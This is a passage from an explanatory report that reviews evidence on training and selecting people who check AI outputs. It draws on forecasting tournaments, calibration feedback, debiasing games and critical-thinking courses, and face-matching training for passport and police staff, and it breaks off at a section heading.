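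People who did better on tests of numeracy and reasoning forecast more accurately in all four years, but they didn't consistently gain more from the training. An employer could therefore expect to benefit from both selecting able people and training them. Measures of grit and open-mindedness did little to predict accuracy, and having taken part in an earlier tournament did not in itself make people significantly more accurate.

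Returning to the same question and forecasting it again was the kind of practice that correlated with accuracy. But the volunteers chose whether to do this, so the correlation may partly reflect how interested they were.

### Did trained people just update more often?

Trained forecasters revised their answers more often than the control group. They made 1.58 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.35 in the control group, and 4.27 in the third year, compared with 1.90. Because the score averages over days, the training might have worked mainly by getting people to come back and check the news.

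Chang and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Their detailed results show a significant path through updating in only two of the four years, the first and the third, although they say in their discussion that the results supported such a path in three. Even in those two years the effect was small. In the first year, updating accounted for about 0.02 of a gap of roughly 0.12 in standardised scores, which adjust for question difficulty. When they held the number of updates constant, training still predicted better scores in every year.

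Two other facts count against the objection. The trained group was already ahead early in the season, before updating could have made much difference. In the fourth year, trained volunteers spent 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing up their reasons, compared with 4.1 for the control group, so they weren't simply working harder.

The analysis isn't fully conclusive, because the volunteers chose how often to update. Updating was also part of what the module taught, so it is a good way for a forecaster to improve. It would help an overseer less, since someone who approves or rejects an output once can't revise the verdict later.

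### Selecting, teaming and combining forecasters

The project is famous for results much larger than 12%, but these came mostly from methods other than training. Its official forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30% (figures collected in Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

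The project also selected volunteers by accuracy. Each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70% kept that status the following year, so luck can't explain most of their success. The best of them scored 0.14 in the second year, when the average trained volunteer scored 0.34.

Teams were also 23% more accurate than individuals on average, a gain about twice the largest effect of training. The project then combined many people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with good records, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The rationale for this last step, called extremising, is that each person has only part of the evidence, so a plain average is too cautious. Extremising remains controversial. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the summary page accompanying Kokotajlo's essay, cites an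 expert who thought its success in the tournaments was a fluke.

These percentages come from different comparisons and can't be added up, but an organisation that copied only the hour of training would get a small part of what made the project successful. To select people as the project did, it would need a record of who had judged well, and few organisations keep one for the people who check their AI systems.

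### Learning from scores

Psychologists were training people's calibration long before the tournaments. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Training people for only three sessions had much the same result.

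Training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's own performance improved their calibration but not their discrimination, while teaching them about the subject matter did the reverse. An overseer given only feedback might know that 30% of their verdicts are mistaken but have no better idea which ones. The hour of training in the tournaments seems to have done somewhat more, as Chang and colleagues report that it improved both calibration and resolution, which is close to discrimination.

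Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration in a working profession. Murphy and Winkler studied American forecasters in the 1970s and found that it rained on close to 30% of the occasions when the forecast was 30%. These forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning, because the outcomes are clear, they find out within a day or so, and they make another forecast the next day. The tournament volunteers had equally clear outcomes and could see their scores, but they often waited months to learn them.

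Most overseers of AI outputs get plenty of practice but rarely find out which of their verdicts were right. Some outputs, such as summaries or advice, have no agreed correct version. A loan officer who follows an AI's recommendation to lend may learn years later that the borrower defaulted, but if the officer turns the borrower down, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid the loan. People contesting a decision about themselves rarely get to practise. Programmers are better placed because they can often run the AI's code and see whether it fails.

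An employer can create the missing feedback by mixing outputs of known quality into the overseers' work and telling them how they did. Given Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results, a few sessions might be enough to correct overconfidence. They found limited transfer to other tasks, which is a reason to choose practice items that closely resemble the real work.

### When the AI forecasts as well as the experts

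By 2026 the best AI forecasters had caught up with very strong human ones. That September, an AI won the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The summer lead was far too small to distinguish from chance. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

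ForecastBench, a separate test, produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute, which runs the test, planned a new round for the autumn. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters in the test had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, so they lacked two of the things that make superforecasters good. The company also suspects that some AI systems largely copy prediction-market prices. These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, but they don't explain the Metaculus results, where the professionals forecast in the same season as the bots.

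These results are discouraging for the use of trained volunteers to check AI forecasts. The training made people about a tenth more accurate than other volunteers, but AI systems now compete with forecasters who are far better than either group. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives many events a 90% chance, and a cautious checker lowers each forecast to 75%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.18 to 0.225, which is 25% worse. That loss in accuracy is about twice as large as the gain from training.

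A checker could still help by looking for specific faults, such as a misread question, a missed news report or a probability copied from a betting market. The contests didn't measure this, because people and bots forecast separately and nobody reviewed anyone else's answer. For questions that resolve soon, an organisation may not need a person to judge each forecast, since it can track the AI's scores instead.

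Some forecasts are hard to score. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but asks how far this extends to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns whether the forecast was good. Human checks would be most useful on questions like this, but the checkers would have no scores to learn from either.

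## Courses and games that teach people to avoid biased reasoning

An overseer can find some faults in an AI's answer before the outcome is known. An AI-written report might conclude that a law reduced crime because crime fell after it passed, or that a supplier is unreliable because of two late deliveries. Someone who knows the relevant rules of reasoning can object to both arguments without knowing much about crime or supply chains. Psychologists have run experiments on teaching such rules since the 1980s. It is fairly clear that people can learn them, but much less clear that they apply them to a different subject without a reminder.

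### Teaching the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers says that a larger random sample tends to reflect its population more closely. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested several ways of teaching this law to 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey. One group read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from a glass urn, first singly, then in fours, then in batches of 25. The bigger batches came closer to the urn's mix of 70% blue and 30% red. A second group read three everyday problems with an explanation of how the law applied to each, and a third group got both lessons.

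Everyone then wrote answers to new problems. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays. A good answer points out that Keith has seen far fewer plays.

People used statistical reasoning on 42% of the problems with no training, 56% after the urn lesson, 54% after the worked examples and 64% after both. The share of these statistical answers that were good also rose, from 54% without training to 71% with both lessons. A group who had read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example did little better than the untrained group, at 44%.

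The type of problem mattered even more than the training. People used statistical reasoning on 75% of problems with obvious randomness, such as the slot machines, but on only 48% of those about sports results and the like, and 33% of those about personal impressions, such as which college a student would like. When they did reason statistically, they did it about equally well on all three types, so the hard part was noticing that the rule applied.

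The trainees took the test right after the lesson and were told that the law might help with many of the problems. In a later experiment, Fong and colleagues found that formal training in statistics could help people even when they were tested outside the training context.

### Do abstract rules transfer?

Teachers long believed in "formal discipline", the idea that studying an abstract subject such as logic improves reasoning about everyday life. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett argue in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that twentieth-century psychologists rejected this idea on scant evidence. Their own study of graduate students in four fields found that training in psychology and in medicine had large effects on reasoning.

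The sceptics' best-known evidence is a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other". The right choice is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. People usually fail to choose the 7, but they have no trouble with a puzzle of the same form about whether sealed envelopes have the right stamp. Many researchers concluded that people reason with rules tied to familiar situations rather than with abstract logic.

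The gumball experiment seemed to favour abstract rules, because people who read worked examples from one type of problem improved just as much on the other types. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) describe a 1991 follow-up that complicated this finding. Fong and Nisbett taught the law of large numbers using examples from one of two subject areas and tested people on both. Immediately after the lesson, the area used for teaching made no difference, but two weeks later people did better in the area they had been taught in.

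An immediate test can therefore overstate how widely people will apply a rule. Aczel and colleagues also doubt that anyone in these experiments learned a purely abstract rule, since the urn was a concrete example. They cite a compromise view in which people use both a general rule and their memory of particular cases, so the rule is easier to recall when a new problem resembles an old one. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes a logic-training experiment that fits this view, because people improved only if they had both lessons in the principles and examples to practise on. On this evidence, a course for overseers should teach the principles and include examples from several subjects.

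### A detective game about bias

IARPA, the intelligence research agency that funded the forecasting tournaments, also paid for computer games meant to reduce bias in analysts. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a neighbour who has disappeared amid a fraud at the drug company where she works. The game targets three biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting those beliefs. The fundamental attribution error is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than other people.

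The game has three levels, each made up of play followed by teaching:

- During play, the player has to make judgments on limited evidence. Eight of these decisions invite confirmation bias.
- At the end of the level, experts define the three biases, suggest ways to avoid them and describe real cases, such as the belief of intelligence analysts that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.
- The player then gets personal feedback on how much bias each decision showed.
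- Finally, the player solves practice problems and gets the results immediately.

In one of the game's practice problems, a cake turned out well when the baker used margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. To test whether the honey was responsible, many people would bake another cake with honey. The game teaches them to leave out the honey, keep the other two substitutes, and see whether the cake is still good. Players also solve card puzzles like Wason's and work out how to find out whether someone is an extravert. The correct approach includes questions that would reveal an introvert.

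Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared this game with a 30-minute video on the same biases. In a second experiment, they compared another game and video on three further biases: anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure or fact you encounter), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and projection (assuming others think and feel as you do). They randomly assigned people to play the game or watch the video once. About 240 people finished the first session of each experiment, and about four in five of them took a follow-up test online.

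| Training | Reduction in bias at once | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

After an hour of play, players kept about three-quarters of their gain for two to three months. They also improved on questions about kinds of confirmation bias that the first game hadn't covered. This is still near transfer, because every test used short questions about bias.

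The first video taught people to recognise and name the biases better than the game did but reduced their bias less, so a quiz on definitions would have made the video look like the better training.

Everyone in these experiments got some training, so Morewedge and colleagues couldn't measure how much people would have improved just by taking the tests. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a study by Rhodes's team that included an untrained group, who watched an unrelated video. The untrained group's bias had also fallen by the delayed test, but by less than the players' had. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the results on anchoring, because answers to the questions meant to measure it weren't consistent enough with one another.

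### An unannounced test

The strongest evidence that such a game changes decisions outside the game comes from a French business school. For *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), the school offered the Terry Hughes game to 318 graduate students as free training in decision-making, and nearly all signed up. Their ordinary courses also included a business case that they didn't know was part of the experiment. Some students happened to play the game before they were given the case, and others were due to play it afterwards.

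In the case, which is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the student runs a motor racing team and must either enter a race or withdraw at a considerable cost. The story and the prize money favour racing. One chart shows the temperatures at which the team's engines have failed, and looks inconclusive by itself. A second shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only someone who compares the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold.

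Of the 108 untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had already played the game. This counts as far transfer because the case differed from the game in subject and format, came from different teachers, and included no reminder of the game.

The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* overstated the effect. It reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the rate fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, a relative reduction of 19%, which is the figure in the journal's current abstract. About 13 more students in every 100 correctly chose not to race, but most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

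How long the effect lasted is less certain. Among students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of the 57 students who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups, but the longer-delay group is also too small to distinguish its rate from that of the untrained students, so it adds little evidence that the effect lasts for weeks.

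The students chose their own training sessions, so more careful people might have signed up for the early ones. The trained group did score higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after adjusting for that score and for grades. It also remained among students who played within a day of the case, where 50% of the trained and 86% of the untrained chose to race, though that comparison involved just 50 people. Sellier and colleagues also didn't register their analysis plan in advance.

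A harder problem is that withdrawing was the only right answer. A student who had only become more cautious from the game would have done well, just as a suspicious overseer does well on a test that contains only wrong outputs. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for the students' confidence and still found an effect, but confidence is an indirect measure of caution. The students' written reasons are also inconclusive. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive fact. A second version of the case, in which the charts showed that racing was safe, would have distinguished better judgment from caution.

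Korteling and colleagues raise a different objection. They suspect that the students had learned a "trick", testing whether a hypothesis is false, which wouldn't cure the broader habit of favouring and remembering evidence that suits one's beliefs. They may be right, but a trick that people use unprompted in a new setting would still be worth teaching to overseers. They also call the effect insubstantial, claiming that only about 19% of the students showed transfer, but that figure is the relative reduction, not a share of students.

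*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) later used the same racing case to train more than half of the analysts who assess national risks, such as floods and wars, for one European government. The analysts and a comparison group of master's students heard a 15-minute lecture on bias and then worked through the case together. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on other subjects.

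The analysts started out less biased than the students, even outside their own field, but the training helped them about as much. After it, they still gave biased answers to at least a third of the items on average. Practice may explain some of the improvement because there was no untrained group. The second test came on the same day, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

### What the reviews found

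Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that either retested people at least two weeks after training or measured real behaviour in a new and realistic setting. Of 52 articles, 12 qualified. All 12 studied retention, over 12 weeks at most, and only the French business school study properly tested far transfer. Eleven of the 12 were about games or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases that matter in intelligence work. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that such training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

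A newer review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), looked at education more broadly and found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 trials with usable comparisons, the pooled average effect was g = 0.26, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.39. The statistic g is the gap between the trained and untrained groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0.26, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training did nothing.

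Even this modest figure may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias (flaws in the research that could distort its result) and saw some sign that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also question whether what students learn carries over beyond the classroom.

The games' results look much better than this average, partly because Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, so the improvement includes any gains from practice. The average also combines good courses with poor ones. An employer choosing an untested course can reasonably expect an average result, but a particular course could do much better.

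### A semester of practice

One course apparently did. Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 American undergraduates, 113 in a critical thinking course and 284 in other introductory philosophy courses. The critical thinking course taught five rules:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).
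- Ignore money and effort that can't be recovered (sunk costs).
- Compare an option with the best alternative, even if it looks good in itself (opportunity costs).
- Don't expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out (the gambler's fallacy).

The teaching had two phases. In the commitment phase, students considered a case so easy that almost everyone applied the rule unprompted. In one case, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Students saw what was wrong, put the rule into words and agreed to it, often in front of the class. They also learned a rhyme for it, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

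The recognition phase took up the rest of the semester and addressed the difficulty that the gumball experiment had revealed, noticing that a rule applies. Students had to do this in harder cases, where their opinions or experience favored a different answer. A student who had rejected the chocolate argument might still accept a similar argument about capital punishment because it suited their politics. The teacher would then remind them of the easy case and let them work out the inconsistency. The course mixed problems for different rules, so students couldn't tell from the week's topic which rule they needed.

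For the test, students read some facts and a conclusion, and rated from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason) how well the facts supported the conclusion. In one question, the facts were that crime in Moldova fell after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. At the end of the course, the trained students had improved on four of the five rules by 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations relative to the others, who had hardly changed. The trained students showed no significant gain on the gambler's fallacy, probably because the question was so easy that both groups did well from the start.

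Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions on the same rules. The table shows their average ratings. Lower ratings are better in the first five rows. The last two rows are sound arguments, which deserve a rating of at least 4.

| Argument | End of course: trained | End of course: others | 16 months later: trained | 16 months later: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 2.32 | 4.26 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
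| Ignores regression | 2.04 | 4.86 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Sunk cost | 1.54 | 5.38 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Ignores opportunity cost | 2.39 | 5.45 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 1.93 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 2.52 |
| Sound argument about a cause | 3.79 | 3.86 | 3.68 | 4.17 |
| Sound argument about a choice | 6.57 | 6.15 | 5.57 | 6.27 |

Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 standard deviations on the four rules, but those figures combine all three rounds of testing. On the last test alone, the gaps between the groups were still large, at 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations. The gap was still more than 80% of its earlier size for opportunity costs and causation, but only about 38% for regression to the mean. These percentages are rough because the questions had changed.

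The two sound arguments tested whether students had merely learned to object to everything. At the end of the course, the full group of trained students had not become significantly harsher on either. After 16 months, the trained students rated the sound arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than the others did, and the faulty arguments on the four rules 1.1 to 2.6 points lower. They had become somewhat more sceptical in general, but much better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Few debiasing studies offer an overseer's employer this kind of evidence, and the French racing case could not provide it.

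The study still has serious weaknesses. Students chose their own courses, so those in the critical thinking class may have been more motivated to reason well. The two groups had similar scores at the start, so this is unlikely to explain such large improvements, but more motivated students might also learn more from any course. Only 28 of the 113 trained students took the last test, and those who remembered the course fondly may have been more likely to reply. Each test had just one question per rule. The format never changed, and the trained students' own teacher was one of the researchers who sent out the questions, which may have served as a reminder. The result is therefore strong evidence of retention, but only of near transfer.

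### Why some gains last

Bishop and colleagues built their course on earlier advice that effective training uses simple and fairly familiar rules, concrete examples, and plenty of practice with feedback. They also spread the practice over months and varied the subjects. This combination is a plausible reason for their success, but they didn't test the parts separately, and they acknowledge that grades or the rhymes might have been the reason.

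Varied examples don't seem to be enough if people get little practice. Aczel and colleagues gave Hungarian students three hours of training on ten biases. For each bias, students compared different-looking cases to find what they had in common, recalled making the mistake themselves and got simple advice on avoiding it. They spent only about a quarter of an hour on each bias and had no practice in the following weeks. Four weeks later, they had improved only on a combined score for four statistical biases. They showed no lasting gain on sunk costs, the rule on which the semester-long course had its largest effect at the end of term.

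The evidence is mixed, but spaced practice probably helps without being essential over a few months. In three of the four studies of repeated play that Korteling and colleagues count, playing a debiasing game twice reduced bias more than playing it once. In one of these, the second session came 10 to 12 days after the first and made no difference on the immediate test, but it did after 12 weeks. But people who played the Terry Hughes game only once kept most of their gain for two months, as did people who learned natural frequencies in a single session. No one has shown that the effect of a single session lasts for a year.

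Feedback also matters less than the first game's large lead over its video suggests. In Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment, the video was nearly as good as the game. Rhodes's team found that after 12 weeks none of their games still outperformed a video on the same biases. An organisation with little money might reasonably start with a good video and some practice problems.

The gambler's fallacy doesn't fit the explanation well, because its rule is simple and students practiced it for the same semester as the others. The course may have produced no gain here only because the test question was easy. But in another study, a game and a slideshow lecture also failed to reduce this fallacy, though both reduced other biases. Some biases may therefore persist despite training that reduces others.

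Weather forecasters provide the clearest case for varied training. Morewedge and colleagues note that forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Years of practice made them good at one kind of problem. Overseers who practise only on the outputs of one AI system may become equally specialised, which would be a problem if their employer replaced the system or gave them a different one to check.

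## Training passport and police staff to check face matches

Like weather forecasters, passport officers get years of practice at one kind of problem, but the officers rarely find out whether they were right. Part of their job is to check the output of face recognition software. When someone applies for a passport, the software compares the new photo with those on file and returns a candidate list of the photos that look most like the applicant. If one of them shows the applicant under a different name, the application is probably fraudulent. The software only ranks the photos, so a person has to decide whether any of them match. Police use similar lists to look for suspects. The *Equitability Report* (2025) from Britain's National Physical Laboratory describes two settings that such systems generally have: how many photos to return and how similar they must be.

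### Passport officers and candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff at the Australian Passport Office with real passport photos and the office's own software. People compared an applicant's photo with a list of eight others and had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say there was no match. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant, taken six to ten years earlier on average.

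The 24 review staff, who check candidate lists along with the rest of an application, had worked at the office for eight years on average. They were right on 48.1% of the lists, while untrained people were right on 47.6%. Seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate the applications that review staff flag, were right on 69.1%.

Half of the lists contained no match, so someone who always answered "no match" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, without catching any fraud.

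The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were about as likely as everyone else to say there was no match. With only seven examiners, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that their skill is mainly in telling similar people apart.

Passport officers struggle to match a photo to the person in front of them. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photos in tests. In a separate comparison, they were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but neither experience nor training predicted which ones.

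### Testing the courses

Agencies mostly try to prevent these mistakes by sending staff on courses, and many treat attendance as proof of competence. Until recently, the only published test of such a course dated from the 1970s, when three days of training did not improve police officers' accuracy. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven current courses and tested four.

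Nine of the eleven courses came from police, passport, border and intelligence agencies in Australia, Finland, Britain and the United States, and two came from a private company. All eleven taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included exercises with feedback. Fewer than half covered the difficulty of matching unfamiliar faces, only two mentioned error rates, and only one cited research to support its content.

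The tests involved 152 novices and 236 practitioners. Most of the novices were in the comparison groups, which took other training.

| Course | Trainees | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | 30 students who took a workplace safety course | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half-day class | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 online workers who took a conflict resolution course | No improvement on any of three tests |
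| Three-day class | 32 British police officers and civilian staff | 20 students who took material already found not to work | Improvement on two tests, none on police casework |

Everyone took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which involves judging whether pairs of studio portraits taken on the same day show one person or two. The other tests resembled the trainees' work more closely, with photos taken months apart or a sharp photo beside a poor one. People took one half of each test before the course and the other, equally hard half afterwards.

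This is good evidence that the short courses had no effect. Towler and colleagues calculated that their results were 33 to 111 times more likely if the online courses didn't work than if they did. For the half-day class, the results were 5 to 14 times more likely if it didn't work. The class didn't help even the trainees who had never taken a course before. More than half had taken one, which might have left them little to learn.

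The three-day class introduced the slow comparison method that examiners use. Its trainees improved on the Glasgow test, reaching 93%, and on a test that included upside-down faces. On pairs like those in criminal cases, such as a mugshot and a CCTV still, they scored 72% after the course, and a comparison group of students scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not show enough detail for the method to work. If so, the course helped least with the images its trainees most needed to judge. The evidence for its gains is weaker than the evidence against the short courses, because the trainees were compared with students and only the online trial assigned people at random.

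### Why 93% of trainees thought they had improved

After the half-day class, but before the second round of tests, 93% of the trainees said it had made them more accurate. So did 31% of the people who had studied conflict resolution instead. The trainees had no new scores to go on, but they had spent half a day learning about faces from an experienced instructor, so it was reasonable for them to assume that this had helped.

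A later experiment shows that trainees' reports of improvement are weak evidence that a course worked. In Towler, Keshwa and colleagues' *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021), one group took a short course that told them to rely on the mouth and the shape of the face, which are poor guides to identity. Their accuracy on the Glasgow test fell from 81% to 74%, yet 86% of them said the course had improved it. In a group whose course did raise accuracy, that figure was only slightly higher, at 91%.

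An agency that judged these two courses by their feedback forms would have rated them about equally. A useless course can also do harm if it makes staff more confident, because they may then be slower to ask for a second opinion.

### What makes examiners better

Examiners consistently outperform untrained people, but the short courses can't be the reason. Examiners may have more talent. The Australian Passport Office had no formal selection when White and colleagues tested its staff, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to seek it out and stay.

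But talent doesn't easily explain why examiners work differently. People with exceptional natural ability, known as super-recognisers, seem to rely on a quick impression of the whole face. Examiners compare one feature at a time, according to the University of New South Wales summary *Forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015). Turning the photos upside down, which disrupts the impression of the whole face, reduces examiners' accuracy less than other people's.

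Examiners also learn on the job for months or years, with senior colleagues who check their decisions and discuss them. Most other staff get between one hour and five days of training, according to UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021). Mentoring has some experimental support, since weak performers did better on their own after working in a pair with a strong one. The evidence for feedback on each decision is mixed. In 2019, Towler and colleagues called for studies that follow trainees over time, which would be needed to separate the effects of mentoring from those of talent and motivation.

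### Teaching people to look at the ears

One way to shorten an apprenticeship is to find out what experts know and teach only that. Towler's team asked examiners to rate how similar each feature was in pairs of photos, and checked which ratings best predicted whether both photos showed the same person. Ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as moles and scars, were the best predictors. Novices paid more attention to eyes and face shape.

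For the 2021 study, the team turned this into slides that took about six minutes to read. In the first experiment, with 20 students in each group, a combined accuracy score rose by 6% among those who learned about ears and facial marks. In the second, with 121 people online, the trained group's accuracy on the Glasgow test rose from 81% to 86%, while the comparison group's fell from 79% to 76%. Towler and colleagues put the gain at about half of the examiners' advantage over novices. It came from better telling matches from mismatches, not from a shift towards one answer. Training had no clear overall benefit when one of the photos was blurry.

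The lesson made people better only at judging pairs of photos that showed two different people. Border officers need to spot such mismatches to catch someone using another person's passport. It didn't help people recognise the same person in two photos, which officers have to do to find duplicate passport applications.

The result has been only partly replicated. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, found a gain of about 5% when one of the faces wore a mask. But Kramer (2023), in *Face matching and metacognition*, gave the slides to 113 people and a comparison course to 107, and found no improvement. The comparison group got worse at telling matches from mismatches in the second half of the test and the trained group didn't, so the slides may have offset some fatigue or boredom. The slides didn't make people better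 at telling which of their answers were wrong. All these studies tested people in the same session as the training, so it isn't known from them whether any benefit lasts.

The latest work on specialists does support the choice of ears. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) showed 27 specialists from US federal agencies two visible faces and a third that was covered, and asked which of the two it matched. The specialists could uncover one feature at a time but lost points for each one after the first. When they chose the features themselves, they decided after uncovering just one 76% of the time, usually the ears. Across the experiment, decisions based on the ears alone were right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Foreheads were just as informative in the few trials that relied on them. The study had no novice group,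 so it couldn't show how much of this was due to expertise.

### Selecting people and combining their judgments

People's natural ability differs by far more than the change any course has produced. In the candidate-list study, individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%. An agency could therefore gain a lot by testing its existing staff and giving the checks to the best of them.

The largest recent test of this idea was in the Berlin Police. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, report that the force invited all of its nearly 18,000 officers, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police images. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory tests scored 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations higher than the rest on each of the five police tests. The wrong answers in the police tests were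 faces that a recognition algorithm had mistaken for the right person, so the tests measured whether officers could avoid the software's errors.

The laboratory tests also missed some officers who excelled on the police material, and super-recognisers differed in which tasks they were good at. Both findings are a reason to select people with a test that closely resembles the job. Ramon helped to develop the police tests and advises the force, so independent confirmation would be useful. The study also does not measure how these officers perform at work.

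Working together also helps. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) sent professionals around the world 20 very hard pairs, each with one masked face. Untrained people got 39.1% wrong, examiners working alone 16.4% and professional teams 9.2%. Teams made fewer errors partly because they declined to decide on some pairs, and their share of correct answers (79.6%) wasn't significantly higher than the lone examiners' (74.8%). The teams also had eight weeks and discussed the pairs, whereas an officer at a counter has seconds.

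Discussing a case as a team is different from pooling independent judgments, which the forecasting tournaments did. Towler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining separate judgments statistically, or combining people's judgments with those of algorithms, raised accuracy substantially. Both methods need more than one judgment per case, but neither requires anyone to become more skilled.

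### When the software influences its checker

Most of these tests showed people faces without telling them what an algorithm had concluded, but in real searches the software may display a similarity score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), people compared a culprit's photo with three candidates, all of them innocent. People thought the candidates with higher scores looked more like the culprit, even though the scores were random. Random criminal histories had a similar effect. In the task with scores, 74% identified an innocent person as the culprit, as did 57% in the task with criminal histories. Hiding this information from whoever compares the faces would remove both influences without any training.

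By March 2026, police in the United States had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

Human checkers can also make the results of good software worse. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people using an algorithm were less accurate than the algorithm alone, because they overturned its correct answers and missed its errors. According to the paper, many modern systems are more than 99.9% accurate when comparing two faces. If software makes one error in 1,000 comparisons, letting people override it helps only if they overturn fewer than about 0.1% of its correct answers, but the passport officers tested in 2014 rejected 6% of valid photos.

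That calculation doesn't apply to every search. Police footage is often dark or blurred, and *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2026) found in simulations that software misses many more matches with such images. A candidate list also usually contains lookalikes that someone has to reject. The paper cites research suggesting that newer algorithms may make this harder, because the wrong faces they return are more convincing.

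### Daily practice without answers

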